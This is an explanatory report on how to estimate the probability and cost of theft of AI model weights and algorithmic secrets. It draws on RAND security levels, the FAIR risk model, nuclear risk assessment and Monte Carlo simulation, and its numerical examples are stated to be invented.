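# Estimating the probability that AI model weights and secrets are stolen

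## Assets, attackers and what a probability of theft means

Thieves would especially want two things from a company that builds advanced AI models: its model weights and its algorithmic secrets. The weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who copies them can run the model and alter it. Algorithmic secrets are unpublished methods and know-how for building better AI systems, held in code, documents and people's heads. Forecasters and security specialists have begun to ask how likely either is to be stolen, and some give numerical probabilities. Much of the theory behind these estimates comes from nuclear safety, where engineers had to assign probabilities to accidents that had not yet happened.

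### Two assets, two kinds of target

Weights are files, which run to terabytes for a frontier model, one that matches or exceeds the best of its day. The American research organisation RAND focused its study of weight security on them because they embody everything a developer has spent on computing power, data and algorithms (RAND (2024)). Training alone reportedly cost $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief avoids that expense and needs only some computing power and knowledge of the model's architecture, the structure the weights fit into, to run the stolen model. The thief may be able to work out the architecture from the weights themselves. The developer's monitoring and usage restrictions no longer apply to the stolen copy.

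The size of the weights helps the defender, though, because a developer can keep terabytes of them on a small number of servers, control who has access and watch for large outbound transfers.

*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extended RAND's work to algorithmic secrets, which it calls insights. These include ways of designing and training a model, improving it after training, running it more cheaply and getting better answers from it. Some fill tens of thousands of lines of code, while others fit into a few sentences and can still be valuable. Participants in the study's expert workshop thought that an idea as important as the transformer's attention mechanism, on which modern language models rest, could leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party. Many employees need the secrets to do their jobs, so copies end up on laptops,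 in messaging tools and in people's memories.

Dean (2025), in *Security Forecast*, a supplement to the AI 2027 scenario of near-future AI development, put rough sizes on the difference. A thief of weights must move about 2 terabytes; a thief of recent secrets may need 1 kilobyte. (Dean calls this a gap of around a million times. On those figures it is nearer two billion.)

A state might steal weights to get a working model at once, without doing its own research, or steal secrets to get better at building models, an advantage that carries over from one generation to the next. Between 2012 and 2023, according to figures that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite, algorithmic improvements halved the computing power needed for a given level of language-model performance roughly every eight months. A government short of advanced chips could therefore use stolen methods to make up part of the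 shortfall. It would still need enough chips, data and engineers to use them, and the methods lose their value once competitors discover them independently. The value of stolen secrets thus depends heavily on who steals them and is harder to predict than the value of stolen weights.

### Five classes of attack, five levels of protection

RAND sorts attacking operations into five classes of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5, and defines five security levels, SL1 to SL5, each meant to stop the corresponding class. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues use the same classes for secrets but a separate scale of protection, because a developer might reasonably guard its weights at level 4 and its secrets at level 2.

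| Class | People and time | Budget | Typical operations | Matching security level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with some expertise, several days | Up to $1,000 | Hobbyists, untargeted attacks | SL1: can likely thwart them |
| OC2 | One broadly capable person, several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Professional hackers making opportunistic attempts | SL2: can likely thwart most |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, several months; or an insider | Up to $1 million | Crime syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | SL3: can likely thwart them |
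| OC4 | 100 people from several professions, one year | Up to $10 million | Standard operations by leading state groups and intelligence agencies | SL4: can likely thwart most |
| OC5 | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge, several years | Up to $1 billion | The few top-priority operations of the most capable states | SL5: could plausibly be claimed to thwart most |

The classes describe operations, not actors. The same intelligence service may run OC4 operations more than 100 times a year and reserve an OC5 effort for a few targets, so calling an asset "secure against a given state" requires a judgement about how badly that state wants it. The budgets also need careful interpretation, because a state that already owns hacking tools and listening posts pays far less for one more operation than a newcomer would.

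The claims in the last column are worded more weakly further down the table. For SL5, RAND says only that such a claim would be plausible, and in 2024 it judged that level not yet achievable.

### What a single percentage leaves out

Suppose an analyst puts the probability of theft at 10%. Nobody can use or dispute that figure without knowing which asset, class of attacker and period it covers. Readers also need to know whether it applies to each attempt (one deliberate operation by one attacker), to each firm-year (one firm observed for one year), or to the chance that at least one firm in the industry has its weights stolen. The analyst must also define the event. Here it is a compromise, which means that an attacker obtains a usable copy of the weights or a material part of the secrets, whether or not anyone notices.

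RAND's scores are easy to misread as probabilities of theft. Its experts rated the feasibility of each method of attack from 1 to 5 for each operational capacity. Each score refers to a single operation against an average technology company with SL1 protection, and an attack counts as a success if it brings the attacker closer to the weights. A high score therefore does not imply a high annual probability of theft at a well-defended developer. The scores can also understate the risk, because RAND warns that many attempts together are more likely to succeed than any one of them.

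A simple formula converts between these units. If compromises occur independently at a steady average rate, the probability of at least one in a given time is

P = 1 − exp(−rate × time).

The term exp(−rate × time) is the probability that no compromise occurs. Suppose a developer faces two OC4 attempts a year, each with a 5% chance of success. The number of attempts is invented. The 5% comes from Dean, who counts a developer as secure at a given level if it has a 95% chance of defeating an attempt by the matching class of attacker to steal the weights in under two months. The rate is 2 × 0.05 = 0.1 compromises per firm-year, so the probability of at least one compromise is 9.5% in one year and 39% in five. With four such developers, the combined rate is 0.4 a year, and the probability that at least one of them loses its weights within five years is 86%. An analyst could therefore report 5%,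 9.5%, 39% or 86% while holding the same beliefs.

The formula can also convert a multi-year probability into an annual one. A 50% chance of theft within five years, at a steady rate, implies about a 13% chance in any one year, not the 10% that dividing by five would give.

Nuclear regulators make the same conversion. *Probabilistic Risk Assessment and Regulatory Decisionmaking* (Siu, Stutzke and colleagues, 2016), a guide from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, starts from an average of about 0.00005 core-damage accidents per reactor-year. Summed over the American fleet, this comes to roughly 0.005 a year, or a 5% chance of an accident somewhere in the country within ten years. The guide acknowledges that this result falsely assumes an unchanging fleet. The assumption is even weaker for theft, because an intelligence service that fails in March may try a better method in June. Two developers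 may also run the same flawed software, in which case their losses are not independent. The formula only converts a rate into a probability, so the rate has to be estimated separately.

### Risk as a list of scenarios

Probability is only part of risk. The definition that nuclear analysts adopted comes from Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, who begin with three questions: what can go wrong, how likely is it, and what are the consequences? Each answer is a triplet of a scenario *s*, its probability *p* and its damage *x*, and the risk is the whole set of them:

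R = {(s₁, p₁, x₁), (s₂, p₂, x₂), …}.

For an AI developer, one scenario might be that an employee leaves with a training method, and another that a state copies the model weights through a compromised supplier.

Kaplan and Garrick object to the common definition of risk as probability times consequence. A 10% chance of losing $10 million and a 0.01% chance of losing $10 billion both give an expected loss of $1 million, but a company that could absorb the first loss might not survive the second. They prefer the phrase "probability and consequence", and a curve that shows, for each size of loss, the probability of losing at least that much. People still multiply the two, even nuclear specialists, because a single figure is easy to compare with a target.

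Any list of scenarios is incomplete, so Kaplan and Garrick add a category for "other" scenarios and give it its own probability. They argue that this probability should be low because nothing in the category has happened yet; any scenario that had happened would be listed separately. This reasoning works for reactors, because a core meltdown is hard to miss, but it works much less well for espionage. Many of the national security experts RAND consulted said that the vast majority of the well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public, so a lack of public reports is weak evidence that no attacks happened.

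### Chance and ignorance

Whether a theft will occur is uncertain for two reasons. Aleatory uncertainty comes from chance. Even someone who knew the true rate of compromise could not predict whether one would occur next year, just as someone who knows a coin is fair cannot predict the next toss. Epistemic uncertainty comes from not knowing the true rate, and better evidence can reduce it.

Different beliefs about the rate of theft can produce the same probability. An assessor who thinks the rate is equally likely to be 0.02 or 0.5 compromises per firm-year should put next year's probability at about 21%. A colleague who is certain that the rate is 0.23 will give the same figure. If a year then passes and both know that no theft took place, the first assessor should drop to about 16%, because a quiet year fits the low rate better than the high one. The colleague has no reason to change the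 estimate. Kaplan and Garrick therefore recommend stating a probability distribution over the possible frequencies. Siu and colleagues explain that when reactor studies report a 5th and a 95th percentile for the accident rate, the spread measures the assessor's own uncertainty about that rate. In most of the older full-scope studies they review, the upper figure is nearly ten times the lower one or more, even though no one was trying to defeat the reactors.

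Leading models have leaked before, but there is no series of past covert OC5 thefts of frontier weights from which to calculate a probability. On the frequency interpretation, a probability is the share of trials in which an event occurs. The trials may be imaginary, such as the same firm operating under the same conditions thousands of times. Siu and colleagues concede that an average interval of 10,000 years between events is "a theoretical concept", useful mainly for calculating other things. A frequency taken from real firms has a different weakness, because it treats the firms as interchangeable, and the few AI developers are hardly interchangeable and change quickly.

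On the other reading, a probability is a degree of belief. Kaplan and Garrick illustrate this with a basket of 1,000 numbered coupons. Someone who puts the chance of theft at 10% is exactly as confident of the theft as they would be of drawing a coupon numbered 100 or lower while blindfolded. The event doesn't have to be repeatable, so this is the natural reading for a one-off theft by a state. Kaplan and Garrick add, following the physicist E. T. Jaynes, that two people with identical knowledge must arrive at the same probability. People in this field rarely have identical knowledge, so an official with access to classified reports and an outside forecaster can disagree widely without either having reasoned badly.

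### Controls, attackers or a number

A developer can describe its security as a list of controls that an auditor can check. RAND's benchmarks take this form: storing weights only on servers at SL2, hardware limits on how fast data can leave at SL4, and two, four and eight independent layers of security at SL3, SL4 and SL5. A complete-looking list does not guarantee that the weights are safe, because one forgotten copy on a poorly guarded machine lets an attacker bypass the other controls. RAND says its benchmarks are not a compliance standard.

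Each security level is defined by the attacker it should be likely to stop, and several developers' safety policies take the same approach. This approach leaves "likely" undefined, and RAND's experts disagreed widely about what would stop an attacker. Some believed that the SL3 controls would suffice against every attacker, while others believed that no system could ever seriously hinder an OC5 operation.

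Giving a number makes that disagreement visible. Dean's 95% replaces "likely" with a specific claim that a critic can reject. Unlike labels, probabilities can also be combined across attempts, firms and years, or weighed against the cost of a new control. Kaplan and Garrick thought this weighing was the whole purpose, because they held that no risk is acceptable or unacceptable apart from the costs and benefits that come with it. Siu and colleagues note that many of a model's uncertainties affect the difference between its estimates before and after a change less than they affect either estimate alone. A developer unsure whether its annual risk is 2% or 20% might therefore still learn which of two controls lowers it more.

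Brass-Gershovich and colleagues decline to quantify the damage from stolen secrets and leave each developer to judge which ones are worth protecting. Their caution is understandable. SL4 is defined by what should happen once an OC4 operation is under way, but an annual probability of theft also depends on how many such operations the developer will face.

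## How the FAIR model breaks down the risk of weight theft

Factor Analysis of Information Risk (FAIR) multiplies the number of attempts by the share that succeed. Analysts who want more detail can split each of these into smaller factors. Jack Jones created the model, and the Open Group, a consortium that publishes technical standards, credits him and Alex Hutton with contributing it to the consortium's work on risk. The Open Group's *Risk Taxonomy (O-RT) Standard*, first published in 2009, defines the factors. Its *Risk Analysis (O-RA) Standard*, first published in 2013, explains how to estimate them. The current versions of both date from November 2021. The FAIR Institute, which promotes the method among companies, keeps its own definitions. Version 3.0 of these is the *Factor Analysis of Information Risk (FAIR) Model* (January 2025).

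### The factors

An analyst begins by fixing a scenario: who attacks, what they attack and what harm follows. "A state service copies the weights of our newest model" would do. FAIR then breaks the frequency of that loss into two products:

attempts per year = contacts per year × probability of action

compromises per year = attempts per year × susceptibility.

| Factor | Definition | Unit | Example in weight theft |
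|---|---|---|---|
| Contact frequency | How often an attacker gets into a position to act against the asset | Contacts per year | An intruder reaches the network that holds the weights |
| Probability of action | The chance that the attacker acts after making contact | Probability | The intruder goes for the weights instead of leaving |
| Threat event frequency | How often attackers act against the asset | Attempts per year | Operations aimed at the weights |
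| Threat capability | The skill, time and resources the attacker can apply | Percentile | How good the intruder is |
| Resistance strength | The most capable attacker the controls can be expected to stop | Percentile | How good the defences are |
| Susceptibility | The chance that an attempt succeeds | Probability | The share of operations that end with a usable copy |
| Loss event frequency | How often attempts succeed | Compromises per year | Thefts per year |
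| Primary loss | The owner's direct loss | Money | Investigating the theft and rebuilding systems |
| Secondary loss | The owner's further loss when other people react | Money, with its own probability | Fines, lawsuits, lost customers |

The Open Group divides contact into three types. Random contact happens when an attacker stumbles on the asset, regular contact comes from a routine such as a cleaner's daily round, and intentional contact happens when the attacker seeks out a target. Whether the attacker then acts depends on how valuable the asset looks to them, how much effort the attack seems to need and how likely they think they are to get caught.

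Secondary loss has its own probability because outsiders may not react. FAIR users call this probability the secondary loss event frequency, although it is a percentage. Primary and secondary losses can each take six forms: lost productivity, response costs, replacement costs, fines and judgments, damage to reputation, and loss of competitive advantage. For stolen weights, loss of competitive advantage is probably the largest, since a thief who copies a file leaves the original in place.

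The Open Group counts only the owner's losses. If someone used a stolen model to attack hospitals, the analysis would include the hospitals' losses only to the extent that they cost the developer money. This leaves out much of what worries governments about weight theft. The FAIR Institute allows non-financial units, such as the probability that a mission fails, which gives a government analyst some room to count wider harm.

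### Comparing capability with resistance

A developer with good records could calculate susceptibility by dividing past compromises by past attempts. Without such records, FAIR users compare the attacker's capability with the strength of the defences:

susceptibility = Pr(threat capability > resistance strength).

The attacker's capability and the controls' resistance strength are both percentiles of a population of attackers. Controls with a resistance strength at the 80th percentile should stop the weakest 80% of attackers and fail against the rest. The analyst gives each quantity a range. Software then draws a random value from each range thousands of times and counts a success for the attacker whenever capability exceeds resistance strength. The susceptibility is the share of draws that are successes.

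Suppose, using invented figures, that state operations are equally likely to fall anywhere between the 80th and 100th percentiles, and a developer's resistance anywhere between the 90th and 98th. Resistance then averages 94, so on average the attackers in the top 6 points of a 20-point range get through, and susceptibility is 30%. If the analyst decides that no state operation ranks below the 90th percentile, the range shrinks to 10 points and susceptibility doubles to 60%. It is hard to imagine what evidence would show which range is right. Even the FAIR Institute's *Threat Capability and Resistance Strength*, a note explaining the two factors, calls them "among the more abstract and difficult concepts" in the model.

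The percentile scale also assumes that an attacker's rank determines the outcome. In the FAIR Institute's account, an attacker who ranks above the whole resistance range always succeeds, and one who ranks below it always fails. The 30% therefore reflects uncertainty about which attacker will try and how good the controls are, not luck during the operation. This matters when the same service tries twice. If each attempt independently has an 8% chance of success, the chance of at least one success is about 15%. If the 8% instead reflects uncertainty about whether the service is capable enough to succeed at all, a second identical attempt leaves the chance at 8%.

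The Open Group assumes that all the factors are independent of one another, but its own definitions make this doubtful. One of the things that drives the probability of action is how vulnerable the asset looks, so stronger controls should reduce both the number of attempts and their success rate. (How attackers respond to defences is a large subject in itself.)

A single state service is especially hard to place on the scale, partly because FAIR's guidance is inconsistent about which attackers to compare it with. The FAIR Institute ranks an attacker against all attackers. The Open Group in places ranks an attacker within a "threat community", a group with similar characteristics. In a draft FAIR Institute guide, *Analyst's Guide to Cyber Risk Data Sources*, Tucker (2025) also tells analysts to estimate capability for a specific community.

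Neither choice works well for weight theft. RAND's OC4 and OC5 operations presumably both rank in the top percentile of all the world's attackers, so that scale barely reflects the hundredfold difference in their budgets. Ranking state services only against one another would separate them, but the group is tiny, and the analyst would have to restate resistance on the same scale, because controls that stop 95% of all attackers may stop no state service. It seems better to skip both percentiles and estimate susceptibility directly for each class of operation, as Dean does in giving the matching class of attacker a 5% chance of success.

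FAIR allows analysts to estimate susceptibility directly instead of deriving it from capability and resistance, which can be circular. *From Reconnaissance to Response* (2026), a FAIR analysis of the 2023 attack on the casino company MGM Resorts, treats susceptibility as a logistic function of the gap between capability and resistance. However, it calculates that gap from a success probability of about 0.739, which gives ln(0.739/0.261) ≈ 1.04. Putting 1.04 back into the function returns 0.739, so the two factors add no information.

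### An invented example with three groups of attackers

The following figures are invented to show the arithmetic. They describe one developer's weights over one year. The three groups correspond roughly to OC3, OC4 and OC5.

| Attackers | Attempts per year | Susceptibility | Compromises per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crime groups | 6 | 1% | 0.06 |
| Ordinary state operations | 2 | 8% | 0.16 |
| Top-priority state operations | 0.2 | 50% | 0.10 |
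| Total | 8.2 | | 0.32 |

A rate of 0.32 thefts a year means one theft about every three years on average. The probability of at least one theft within a year is 1 − exp(−0.32), or 27%. The FAIR Institute treats a loss event frequency of 1 in 20 years as a 5% annual probability. That shortcut works well at low rates, but here it would give 32%.

Crime groups make nearly three-quarters of the attempts but account for less than a fifth of the expected thefts. An analyst who combined all 8.2 attempts would find an average susceptibility of about 4%, which doesn't match any of the three groups. The Open Group advises using separate scenarios for attackers who differ markedly in capability, method or frequency.

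The analyst can also split the two ordinary state attempts into contacts and probability of action. For example, state intruders might get into a position to reach the weights eight times a year and try to steal them a quarter of the time, which gives 8 × 0.25 = 2 attempts. Forty contacts with a 5% probability of action would also give two attempts, so the rest of the calculation would stay the same.

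The split helps the developer choose between controls, because different controls act on different factors. Moving the weights to a more isolated network reduces contacts, visible monitoring may deter action, and stronger authentication raises resistance. Halving those eight contacts would lower the total rate to 0.24 and the annual probability to 21%, while halving the success rate of top-priority operations instead would lower the probability only to 24%.

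### Intruders who stay, and insiders

Contact frequency is hard to define for an intruder who keeps access to a network. The FAIR Institute's example of contact is a criminal who knows of a web application and has unimpeded network access to it. That criminal is always in contact, so there is no obvious way to count the contacts. A state service that broke into a developer's network in January and still has access in September might count as one contact, or as one for every login. *A Framework to Quantify the Probability of Future Cyber Loss Events* (Peters and Eian, 2026) names contact frequency and susceptibility as the factors that are difficult to put into practice and estimate.

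The order of the factors is also wrong for a planned theft, because a service that sets out to steal weights decides to act before it makes contact. Its probability of action is close to 100%, so contact frequency is effectively the number of attempts. Separating contact from action fits better when a service breaks into many technology companies and then looks for something worth taking. Tucker notes that a company's own logs do not show how an attacker makes decisions, and reports that most analysts skip both factors and estimate attempts directly. That seems sensible for weight theft.

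The number of attempts and the success rate also need to use the same unit. Tucker suggests intrusion alerts and scanning activity as evidence for threat event frequency, but a single state operation might set off thousands of alerts, or none. Two operations a year with an 8% success rate give 0.16 expected thefts a year, as do 1,000 alerts a year with a 0.016% success rate. An analyst who multiplied the 1,000 alerts by the 8% rate would predict 80 thefts a year.

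FAIR's upper factors, the number of attempts and the success rate, fit insiders better than its lower ones. An employee who works with the weights has contact with them every working day but will almost certainly never try to steal them. Ranking the employee's skill against all attackers is also not very informative, because authorised access already gets them past many of the controls. In an example from the FAIR Institute's *FAIR Risk Terminology*, malicious insiders make 0.1 attempts a year with a 25% chance of success, which gives 0.025 losses a year, or one every 40 years. (The same table lists one loss a year for 10 lost laptops a year at 1%, which should be 0.1.) Adding these malicious insiders to the three groups above would raise the total rate to 0.345 a year and the annual probability of theft to 29%.

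The Open Group calls a risk "unstable" if losses are rare only because attempts are rare, and no control would prevent the losses. It gives rogue database administrators as an example. At an AI developer, a foreign service could quickly increase the number of attempts by bribing or threatening employees. The analyst would then have to count such an operation under either insiders or state attackers, but not both.

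### Thefts nobody notices, and secrets that leak

The Open Group counts an incident as a loss event only if the loss is observable. It classifies an undetected intrusion, even a long-running espionage operation, as a threat event until someone detects it, reasoning that an owner cannot respond to a loss or put a value on it without knowing about it. This definition may suit a company budgeting for the costs of incidents, but it suits weight theft badly because a thief can run a stolen model for months without the developer knowing.

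Suppose the developer in the invented example would notice every theft by criminals but only a quarter of the thefts by states. The Open Group's loss event frequency would then be 0.06 + 0.25 × 0.26 = 0.125 a year, which gives a 12% annual probability. The actual annual probability of theft would still be 27%. The FAIR Institute's version 3.0 does not require detection, so two analysts could both follow FAIR correctly and report figures that differ by a factor of two.

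Weight theft is easier to count than the theft of secrets, because at some moment the attacker has a usable copy. Secrets often leak in pieces, as employees change jobs or talk carelessly. Huwyler (2025), in *Standardized Threat Taxonomy for AI Security, Governance, and Regulatory Compliance*, points out that existing risk models have not been adapted to AI threats that develop continuously. Huwyler's example is drift, the gradual loss of a model's accuracy as the world changes, but a slow leak of know-how raises the same difficulty.

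An analyst can apply FAIR to secrets by setting a threshold for what counts as a compromise. The threshold might be the point when a rival first has enough information to reproduce a particular training method. Each important method then becomes a separate asset with its own loss event frequency. With this threshold, small leaks do not count until they add up to a whole method. For slow, general leakage, it may be more useful to estimate how many months of its lead the developer loses each year, which FAIR's count of events does not measure.

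### FAIR in published work on AI

The FAIR Institute's guidance on AI is aimed mostly at companies that use AI models. *A FAIR Artificial Intelligence (AI) Cyber Risk Playbook* covers five sources of risk, including building a foundation model, but its sample result is a 5% chance that employees will leak sensitive information through a chatbot in the next year, at a cost of $5 million. *FAIR Cyber Risk Analysis for AI Part 1* uses a similar scenario, in which an employee carelessly pastes source code into a chatbot.

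Two other FAIR Institute publications come closer to covering weight theft. *Navigating the New Frontier*, on the risks of buying AI from suppliers, lists the security of model weights among the things customers should assess in a language model provider, but doesn't quantify it. The scenario list in the *FAIR Cyber Risk Management Framework* (2025) includes nation-states, privileged insiders and trade secrets, which an analyst could combine into a weight-theft scenario. The AI attacks it names are prompt injection, model evasion and training data poisoning.

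Outside the Institute, Huwyler includes model theft in a list of threats intended for quantitative risk models but gives no frequency or loss for it. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) breaks risk down much as FAIR does, into attempts per actor per year, the probability of success at each step of an attack, and the damage from each success. It applies this breakdown to people who misuse AI and does not cover model theft. None of these publications gives a worked figure for weight theft.

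### Are the inputs just guesses?

Many security practitioners doubt that FAIR's inputs count as estimates. *Modelling cyber risk*, an article from 2018 or earlier on the trade site Risk.net, describes FAIR as the most common way for banks to quantify cyber threats. In it, Rohan Amin, JP Morgan's chief information security officer, calls modelling the expected loss from a particular cyber event "at best, a guess". Critics also say that FAIR's outputs can be no more reliable than its inputs.

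Peters and Eian, of the Norwegian security company Mnemonic, make the narrower criticism that FAIR defines the factors without prescribing a full procedure for collecting the data or for choosing and checking the probability distributions. They propose replacing some of the judgement with security records. Using 12 weeks of data on 110,924 machines at 23 organisations, they trained a model to predict which machines would be involved in a security incident the following week. It scored 0.90 on a measure of how well it ranked the machines, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. But they had roughly 1,300 cases of machines involved in incidents to learn from. No AI developer has nearly that many cases of states trying to steal its weights, so this approach cannot yet supply the most important inputs.

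FAIR's defenders reply that colour-coded ratings also rest on guesses, but hide them. The Open Group points out that "severe" means different things to different people. It adds that a 5 on a five-point scale is probably not five times as bad as a 1, so multiplying a likelihood score by an impact score gives a number with no clear meaning. When analysts disagree, the Open Group advises them to compare their assumptions, then move to more detailed factors on which they may agree. They can also run the calculation with each set of assumptions.

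In the invented example, breaking down the risk shows two analysts which of their disagreements matters more. If one expects a top-priority state operation every five years and the other expects one every 50, their annual probabilities of theft are 27% and 21%. If they instead disagree about the success rate of ordinary state operations, with one putting it at 8% and the other at 30%, the probabilities are 27% and 53%. They should therefore spend their time on the second disagreement, which they might never have discovered if both had simply rated the risk "red".

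The defenders are right about colour ratings, but exposing the guesses behind an estimate does not make them more accurate, and breaking the estimate into parts can widen its range. The Open Group illustrates this with the number of plays Shakespeare wrote. Someone familiar with the plays might say 20 to 40, while multiplying a working life of 10 to 30 years by one to three plays a year gives 10 to 90. The Open Group therefore recommends estimating the highest-level factor for which there is good evidence, and breaking it down further only where the evidence for its parts is better.

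Most of the better evidence on weight theft is about the developer's own defences, which the developer can test by hiring people to attack them. The developer knows far less about how many states will try to steal the weights. The result should be only as precise as this evidence allows. The Open Group's rule is that a result can have no more significant figures than its least precise input, so the 0.32 in the example should be 0.3, and the 27% is better described as "about a quarter". Even the rounded figures don't show how uncertain the inputs are, so the Open Group wants analysts to enter each factor as a range that they are 90% sure contains the true value, and to use simulation to carry those ranges through to the result.

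## Simulating losses and the size of the worst cases

Multiplying two ranges takes more care than multiplying two numbers. An analyst who multiplies the two low ends and then the two high ends gets too wide a range, because independent inputs are rarely both at their extremes. Monte Carlo simulation avoids this by drawing each uncertain input at random many times and recording the spread of results. For thefts over one year, the procedure is:

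1. Draw an average number of attempts per year and a success rate from their ranges.
2. Draw the number of attempts that actually happen this year, which varies by chance around that average.
3. Decide at random whether each attempt succeeds, using the success rate.
4. Draw a loss for each success.
5. Add up the year's losses.
6. Repeat thousands of times. Then plot, for each size of loss, the share of simulated years in which the total exceeded it.

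The plot is a loss exceedance curve, the kind of curve that Kaplan and Garrick preferred to a single figure for risk. Banks model operational losses in much the same way. Malavasi, Peters and colleagues (2021), in *Cyber Risk Frequency, Severity and Insurance Viability*, write the year's loss as

Z = Y₁ + Y₂ + … + Y_N,

where N is the random number of losses and each Y is the random size of one. Analysts usually assume that N and all the Ys are independent. That is doubtful for weights, because a second thief who copies the same model in the same year takes little more from the developer, though the model is now in another government's hands.

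### Ordinary state operations, with ranges

In the previous section's invented example, ordinary state operations made two attempts a year, each with an 8% chance of success. Suppose the analyst is now 90% sure that the number of attempts is between 0.5 and 8 a year, with a median of 2, and 90% sure that the success rate is between 2% and 32%, with a median of 8%. Both ranges run from a quarter of the median to four times it, which fits a lognormal distribution, where the logarithm of the quantity follows a bell curve.

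With lognormal inputs the rate of compromise can be worked out by hand:

- A 90% interval reaches 1.645 standard deviations either side of the median, so each input has a standard deviation of ln 4 / 1.645 = 0.843 on the log scale.
- The medians multiply: 2 × 0.08 = 0.16 compromises a year.
- The squared standard deviations add, so the rate has a standard deviation of √(0.843² + 0.843²) = 1.192.
- The 90% interval runs from 0.16 divided by exp(1.645 × 1.192) = 7.1 to 0.16 multiplied by it, or about 0.02 to 1.1.
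- The mean is 0.16 × exp(1.192² / 2), or about 0.33.

(About one draw in 700 gives a success rate above 100%. The simulation should set those draws to 100%, which hardly changes the result. It is a coincidence that 0.33 is so close to the 0.32 that the earlier example gave for all three groups of attackers together.)

The mean is twice the median because the distribution is lopsided. A rate can be at most 0.16 below the median but can be 1 or 2 above it. The highest tenth of the draws account for nearly half of the mean, and 72% of the draws fall below the mean.

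To produce a single annual probability of theft, the simulation converts each drawn rate into a probability and averages the results, which gives 22%. Calculating the probability directly from the median rate gives 15%, which is too low, and calculating it from the mean rate gives 28%, which is too high. The mean rate overstates the probability because very high rates raise the mean without limit, while the probability they imply can't exceed 100%. The 22% is the right figure for a bet on whether a theft will happen next year, but it doesn't show how uncertain the analyst is about the rate. The annual probability is 2% at the low end of the interval for the rate and 68% at the high end.

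Simulating several years introduces another possible error. If the software draws a new rate for each year, the chance of at least one theft in five years is 71%. If it draws one rate and keeps it for all five years, the chance is 56%. The case for keeping one rate is that the analyst is mostly uncertain about fixed facts, such as how often capable states attack this developer and how well its defences work. But attackers and defences do change, so the true chance is probably between the two figures.

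The calculation also assumes that the number of attempts and their success rate are unrelated. A government that badly wants the weights might both try more often and put more skill into each attempt. If the two inputs always rose and fell together, the median rate would still be 0.16, but the mean would double to about 0.66. If attackers who tried more often were less careful, the inputs would move in opposite directions and the range would narrow. Analysts using FAIR software that treats the factors as independent may not notice that they are making this assumption.

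### What a theft costs the developer

The developer pays to investigate the theft and rebuild its systems, and may lose revenue if the thief or the thief's customers compete with it. According to *The China Clause* (Zhou, 2026), when Anthropic filed for its stock market listing in October 2026, it warned investors that copying of its models could make its products less distinctive and let competitors launch cheaper ones. The company also described its weights as high-value targets for state espionage.

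Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts Anthropic's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 at $16.8 billion. If a theft cost a developer of that size 1% of one quarter's revenue, the loss would be about $170 million, and at 20% it would be about $3.4 billion. A state that stole the weights for its own intelligence service might take no customers from the developer, since it may not have the spare computing power to serve them.

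One quarter is a reasonable period to use because a stolen model loses its advantage once anyone can download an equally good one. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, found that the best open-weight model on 3 December 2026 had a score that a publicly available closed model had first reached 93 days earlier. If the gap stays that wide, weights stolen on the day a leading model is released will keep their advantage for about three months, and weights stolen two months later will keep it for about one month.

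The gap varies over time and between models. It was 64 days when the open-weight model Kimi K3.1 Pro came out in November, and it widened by a day every day after that. Several other flagship open models were roughly two to six months behind at launch. Epoch AI, a research group, found an average gap of four months since January 2026, and Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimated 4.4 months from data on the length of tasks that models can complete. The choice of test matters more. *How far behind are open models?* reported a gap of four to six months on public benchmarks but eight to ten on private ones, whose questions developers cannot see. A lag measured on public tests may therefore understate how long a stolen model stays valuable.

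These comparisons also start from the release date. The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models Is a National Security Priority* argues that the greater risk to American interests is the theft of models that developers are still testing or using internally. A thief who took such a model three months before its release would have an advantage of about six months instead of three. An intruder who kept access to the network could take each new model as it appeared, so the advantage would not run out.

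Algorithmic secrets lose value on a different schedule, because releasing a model's weights doesn't necessarily reveal how the developer trained it. An analyst could start with the computing costs a secret saves. A method that halves the cost of a $1 billion training run is worth $500 million per run to a rival, until the rival discovers it independently.

In the worked example, the developer's loss from a theft of weights again follows a lognormal distribution, with a median of $1 billion and a range of $100 million to $10 billion. These figures are invented, though the revenue calculation suggests they are not absurd.

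### What it costs everyone else

The public's losses arise when a thief uses the model, free of the developer's restrictions, for purposes such as cyberattacks or weapons research. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the American security think tank CNAS, describes how Chinese military and surveillance agencies already use Chinese developers' models, and warns that more capable models would make state intrusions faster and harder to detect. The report is about distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on another model's answers, but a state could use stolen weights in the same ways. Just Security, also writing about distillation, distinguishes the harm to American companies from the government's interest in keeping such capabilities out of Chinese military and intelligence systems.

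Estimating a range for the public's loss is much harder. The estimate should count only the harm that the theft adds, which depends on what the thief could have done otherwise. A state that can download a model three months behind the best, or distil one, has less to gain from stealing. According to CNAS, nobody has measured the gain from distillation directly because researchers would have to train the same Chinese model twice, with and without the copied answers, at a cost of hundreds of millions of dollars. Estimating the gain from stolen weights requires a similar comparison with what would have happened without the theft.

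The gap between open and closed models also limits the developer's loss more than the public's. A state that uses a stolen model to break into a power grid keeps its access after the model is out of date. As a capability spreads, any one theft matters less, but the capability itself may do more harm. Sytsma (2026) points out in *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* that the cost of reproducing a capability tends to fall once a developer has demonstrated it, so more actors have a reason to acquire it.

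An analyst can split the public's loss into scenarios. In most, the thief gets a useful model a few months early and little else happens. In a few, the model contributes to a disaster. If 1% of thefts led to $1 trillion of harm, that scenario would add $10 billion to the expected loss from each theft, but if the share were 0.01%, it would add $100 million. Evidence that could distinguish between these two shares is hard to imagine, which is a good reason to show the scenario separately instead of averaging it with the others.

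Losses to the developer and losses to other people need separate curves, because a quiet theft by an intelligence service may cost the developer almost nothing even if the consequences for others are severe.

### Reading the curve

Combining the developer's invented range of losses with the simulated rate of theft gives these points:

| Cost to the developer | Chance of at least one theft this year costing more |
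|---|---|
| $0 | 22% |
| $100 million | 21% |
| $1 billion | 13% |
| $10 billion | 1.6% |
| $100 billion | 0.02% |

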